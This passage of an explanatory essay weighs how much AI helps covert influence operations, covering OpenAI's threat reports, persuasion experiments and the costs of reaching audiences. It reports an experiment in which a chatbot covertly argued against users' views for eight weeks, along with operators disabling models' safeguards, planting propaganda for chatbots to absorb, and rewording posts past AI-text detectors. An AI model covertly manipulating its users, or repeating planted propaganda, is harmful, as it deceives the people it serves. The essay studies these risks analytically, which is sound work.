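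*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed a wider body of research and also concluded that people had overestimated AI's effect on the 2024 elections. Much of its evidence comes from studies of ordinary campaigning. Advertisers spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta during the 2024 US presidential election, yet an earlier review of 40 field experiments found that, on average, campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. If open, well-funded campaigns barely change votes, covert ones with less money are unlikely to do better.

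This is strong evidence about votes in national elections, but influence operations often have other aims. CopyCop mainly aims to weaken support for Ukraine, and a story that convinces a few members of Congress can do that without changing any votes in an election.

### How OpenAI rates the campaigns it finds

Reports of malicious use are no longer scarce. By October 2026, OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations that used its models, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes others that used Claude. But these reports mostly support the June 2023 claim about distribution. OpenAI's first report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), found that the campaigns had gained no significant audience from using OpenAI's services. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, said in an interview carried by LAist that AI helped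 with volume and translation but did not overcome the main challenge, distribution.

OpenAI rates each operation from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020. In Category 1, activity stays on one platform and does not spread beyond the operation itself. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) places two Chinese campaigns in this category. Category 2 covers activity on several platforms with little evidence that real people shared it, as in OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025). An operation in Category 3 has begun to reach real communities on several platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives a borderline example, a fake think tank with small audiences.

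An operation is in Category 4 if mainstream media have published its material, as with two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). It is in Category 5 if politicians or celebrities amplify it, and in Category 6 if it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence. OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

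| Reported | Operation and origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | VAGue Focus, Chinese-speaking operators | Social media posts and fake profiles | Low end of 2 |
| February 2026 | Fish Food, Russia | Posts for a large network on Telegram and X | Top of 3 |
| February 2026 | Trolling Stone, several countries | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Low end of 4 |
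| February 2026 | No Bell, Russia | Articles for African news sites | Low end of 4 |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs, China | Comments and cartoons | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute, Russia | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Low end of 3 |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark, Russia | Internal reports | 5 |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines, Iran | Articles, pitches to editors and comments | 4 for the articles, 2 for the comments |

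The ratings describe where a campaign's material appeared and are a poor guide to how many people saw it. Fish Food supplied posts to Rybar, a Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, and received a Category 3 rating. Trolling Stone's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but the campaign received a Category 4 rating because regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles.

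One Fish Food operator generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed had more than 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57, on an account with 827 followers. The tweets were worded differently, so this was not a controlled test, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the writing. However, accounts usually gain followers by posting things people want to read, so content may have mattered earlier.

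OpenAI sees only the campaigns that use its own models, and it has an interest in finding that they did little harm. Its February report shows how much it can miss. In October 2025 a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Other reports from this user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on the operation's own machines.

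The refusal therefore didn't prevent the campaign, but hardly anyone saw it. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI traced had more than four views. According to the user, the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. This supports CSET's advice to target the accounts rather than the text.

### Getting into real newspapers

Across the 30 operations, OpenAI found that those placing material in real news outlets tended to reach further than those relying on fake social media accounts. Dark Clark, the only one to reach Category 5, used rather little AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), Dark Clark's Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they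 were working for.

The operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima under the name of a Peruvian education authority, telling them to hold events that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. The Peruvian and Polish press covered the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to it. OpenAI did not accept the operators' claims at face value, because they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But the best-documented result came from a single email, which anyone could have written without AI.

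AI seems to have mattered more to Bogus Bylines. Its Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors in the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. Darren Linvill, a Clemson researcher who worked on the DCWeekly study, credited AI with making the articles sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

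Nobody knows how many of the articles editors would have accepted without AI, and OpenAI thought that both operations closely resembled pre-AI ones. But operators in other countries have used the same method. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese company that placed Spanish articles in mainstream Latin American media, and 53 online articles carried the name of No Bell's invented Norwegian-trained expert. An editor who accepts an article gives the propagandist an existing audience for free, and to be accepted the article needs competent prose in the right language. For campaigns of this kind, Kapoor and Narayanan's statement that AI "does nothing" to reduce the cost of distribution is too strong.

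## Whether AI can also win an audience

Bogus Bylines reached readers because editors accepted its articles. Critics of the distribution argument have proposed several other ways AI could help a campaign reach people or persuade more of those it reaches.

### Varied wording

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied to Kapoor and Narayanan in 2023, in Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs*. He agreed that propagandists often find it harder to reach people than to make content. But he argued that platforms control access partly by filtering text, and a propagandist could train a language model to write text that passes the filter. Lambert expected this to hurt small platforms such as Bluesky and platforms with weak moderation such as Twitter. He thought Meta would probably cope because it also has better ways to check accounts.

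Kapoor and Narayanan addressed a similar worry about fraudulent emails in their June 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They thought varied text would make these emails only slightly harder to catch, if at all, because filters also examine the sender and any links or attachments. This argument is less reassuring for propaganda, since a political post needs no link or attachment.

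*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared copied posts with paraphrased ones. The researchers collected near-identical posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about fraud in the 2020 election and one about Covid-19, and had ChatGPT paraphrase them. The paraphrases' vocabulary was 44% more varied, while their similarity in meaning fell by only about 7%. The researchers then showed posts to 1,200 people. In the copied and paraphrased groups, seven of every ten posts repeated the campaign's message.

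People who saw paraphrased posts perceived more public support for the false narrative than the control group did. Copied posts had no significant effect on perceived support, but they also didn't differ significantly from paraphrased posts, so the experiment doesn't show that rewording creates a stronger impression of consensus. Copied posts, but not paraphrased ones, made people less willing to share the message, though the difference between the two fell just short of significance. Neither kind changed belief in the sample as a whole. In an exploratory analysis, paraphrased posts raised belief in the exact claims more among Republicans than among Democrats.

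Rewording may help more with avoiding detection. Dash and colleagues tried five AI-text detectors, whose average accuracy on the election posts ranged from 51% to 64%, when guessing would give 50%. But a platform could try looking for posts with similar meanings, whether or not a machine wrote them. The researchers found the original copied posts this way, and paraphrasing barely changes a post's meaning. The method would also catch ordinary people who repeat a popular opinion. The study did not test it on reworded posts, or test the posts on a live platform.

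### Recommendation feeds

Kapoor and Narayanan's June essay also includes a remark that counts against their own claim about distribution. Writing about entertainment, they said that on platforms like TikTok "it only matters what the content is, not who created it", and that some synthetic videos already had tens of millions of views. A video that a platform recommends gets its views for free, whereas ten million advertising views would cost $500,000 at the Yale price of $50 per thousand, or about €6,300 at the lowest price that NATO's researchers paid.

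Cheap content helps here because each video is a gamble. If each has a chance q of taking off, the chance that at least one of n videos does so is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

Suppose q, the chance that a single video becomes a hit, is one in a thousand. A campaign that can afford 100 videos has about a 10% chance of a hit, and one that can afford 3,000 has a 95% chance. The cost of making videos then largely determines whether the campaign finds an audience.

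The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but a platform that recognises an operation can remove all its accounts at once. Other people can also make cheap videos, which compete for places in the same feeds. Above all, q may be much lower for propaganda than for entertainment. The videos attacking Takaichi got almost no views, and Shadow Play's got millions, but those views may have been fake, so these cases can't be used to estimate q.

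### Agents that run accounts

Maintaining fake accounts often costs more than the posts, as Musser noted, but AI agents, which can operate software and complete tasks by themselves, could take over that work. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which Gary Marcus co-wrote and Science published in 2026, describes what this might look like. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal in varied language, adjust to people's reactions in real time, work across platforms and need little human oversight.

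Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated fixed scripts. An AI swarm could look for receptive communities, try many versions of a message, keep the ones that get a response and stay active for months. Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus, because people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. They present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms respond. Platforms have mixed motives, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that their revenue depends on.

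Schroeder and colleagues treat the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign as an example of the limits of human-run operations, which they think AI swarms could overcome. Only 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues would be right if the agency had been too slow or had posted too little. But if few users were interested in such accounts, as Simon, Altay and Mercier's work suggests, a swarm might only give the same people more to read.

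In September 2026 the New York Times reported that Iran and China had run influence campaigns using AI agents built on freely available Chinese models, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the Times story, adds that groups in Israel had done the same. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. Unnamed US officials said it was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. In most cases the operators had turned off the models' safeguards.

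These campaigns show that AI can reduce the labour of distribution as well as writing, contrary to the June essay. But they were crude, according to the Times, and they don't show that AI can attract an audience. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, but doubts that they changed anyone's mind. His doubt is only an impression, but there is little firm evidence against it. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can improve both the quality and quantity of foreign campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

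### Propaganda written for chatbots

A campaign might also reach people through the chatbots they already use. Schroeder and colleagues point to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that copy articles across hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests they exist mainly for the programs that collect web pages for language models. If developers train a model on these pages, it may repeat their claims. A chatbot that searches the web could repeat the claims sooner, without retraining.

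Getting chatbots to repeat propaganda would spread it with little effort, since the chatbot's developer has already attracted the users. It would also give propagandists a use for the huge volumes of text that human readers ignore. The design of the propaganda sites suggests that their operators want this, but it doesn't show that chatbots repeat the sites' claims. A planted claim about a major event has to compete with many reliable accounts of it. The risk should be greater for obscure subjects, and for invented stories that no reliable outlet has yet had reason to cover. A chatbot searching for such a story might find only the propaganda. If so, publishing accurate information on neglected subjects would help, as would excluding known propaganda sites from search results.

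### What a conversation costs

In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, Narayanan and Kapoor called personalised conversation probably the biggest threat from language models. Later research supports their concern about conversation more than their concern about personalisation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in the UK in which conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages. Models that supplied more facts were more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the listener made little difference.

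People have to agree to a conversation before it can persuade them. Most experiments skip the first step because they pay people to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) examined both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, the Yale study that used the $50 advertising price.

Two experiments, with more than 10,400 participants in total, compared the persuasiveness of chatbots and videos. In the first, some people talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot claimed to be human. The second experiment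 used a newer model, three political issues and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot was again no more persuasive than the videos.

Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost per persuaded person, which is the cost of reaching one person divided by the share of those reached who change their view. They assumed that a video advertisement would have only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, because the participants had to watch it and had instructions to pay attention. This reduces the 5-point effect to 0.05 points, or one person in 2,000. At $50 per thousand views, each view costs 5 cents, so the cost per persuaded person is

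$0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

For the chatbot, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to it. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, counting anyone who sent at least one message. Adding 5 cents for running the model gives $3.68 per conversation. If each conversation has the full 5-point effect, the cost per persuaded person is

$3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74.

They also tried offering $1 for a conversation and calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

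| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot's cost advantage over video depends almost entirely on how much the video's experimental effect is discounted for real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts what share of that effect would remain outside the experiment. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%, and they used the lowest. If d is the share that remains, video costs $0.05 / (0.05d), or $1/d, per person persuaded. At the median, that is about $7, a tenth of the chatbot's $74. Video is cheaper than the chatbot if d exceeds about 1.4%.

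Treating the two differently is partly justified, because people who answer an advertisement for a chatbot have chosen to talk to it. But counting the chatbot's full effect is too generous. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the paid participants engaged with the chatbot more than the people they found through Meta did. Their estimate also counts conversations in full even when the person sent only one message.

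Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the $1 reward, or 0.9%, sent the chatbot at least two messages. Multiplying that share by the conversation's 5-point effect gives 0.044 points per person who saw the advertisement. This is slightly less than the 0.05 points assumed for the video, even though the conversation is supposedly a hundred times as effective. A video can play before something the viewer wants to watch, whereas people have to stop what they are doing and type about politics to use the chatbot. Fewer people might respond to a sender they trust less than Yale, since people tend to respond better to universities.

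American campaigns met the same problem in the 2026 midterm elections. Some used AI agents that could hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If the campaign had texted 100,000 people, 1,700 would have replied, and a 5-point effect among them would have changed 85 minds.

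### More persuasive models

Newer models are better persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with models from 2025. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. If the lasting effect of a conversation grew in the same proportion, from 5 points to 7.5, the $74 estimate would fall to about $49, though people would still have to agree to talk to the chatbot.

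In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for persuading people, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did on a 100-point scale. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did, so the effect isn't limited to survey answers.

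Hackenburg and colleagues also found a likely reason. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The ability to write a lot quickly therefore does increase persuasion once someone is paying attention. But the conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would give that much time to a stranger's replies on social media.

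Most of these experiments used arguments about policy, which need not be false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested falsehoods by asking 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, though a later correction reversed the increase. Chatbots that argued for the conspiracy theory had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, so a campaign could not count on the people it persuaded to spread its message.

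### Chatbots that people already use

An outside campaign still has to invite people to its own chatbot, even though more than a billion people now use chatbots. It can't put its arguments into someone else's chatbot, except perhaps by planting text on the web. Chen and colleagues put daily chatbot users at 121 million in March 2025. Use has grown enormously since then, yet the 1.7% response to campaign texts in 2026 is not much better than the response to Chen and colleagues' advertisement.

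By contrast, the developer of a popular chatbot, or a government that could compel the developer, would pay almost nothing for exposure. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much such control might achieve by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

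Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The covert effect may have been small because covert arguments are weak, or because people rarely raised the subject. If people rarely raised it, covert persuasion could have more influence on subjects they often discuss with chatbots.

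A 1-point shift also matters more when exposure costs almost nothing. Across a billion users, it would amount to 10 million people. This assumes that the result holds for other countries and issues, that nobody notices, and that rival chatbots don't shift opinion the other way. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, and that some of these conversations are about politics. Someone who asks a chatbot which side is right, without being invited to talk about politics, has already given it the attention that the Yale researchers had to pay for.
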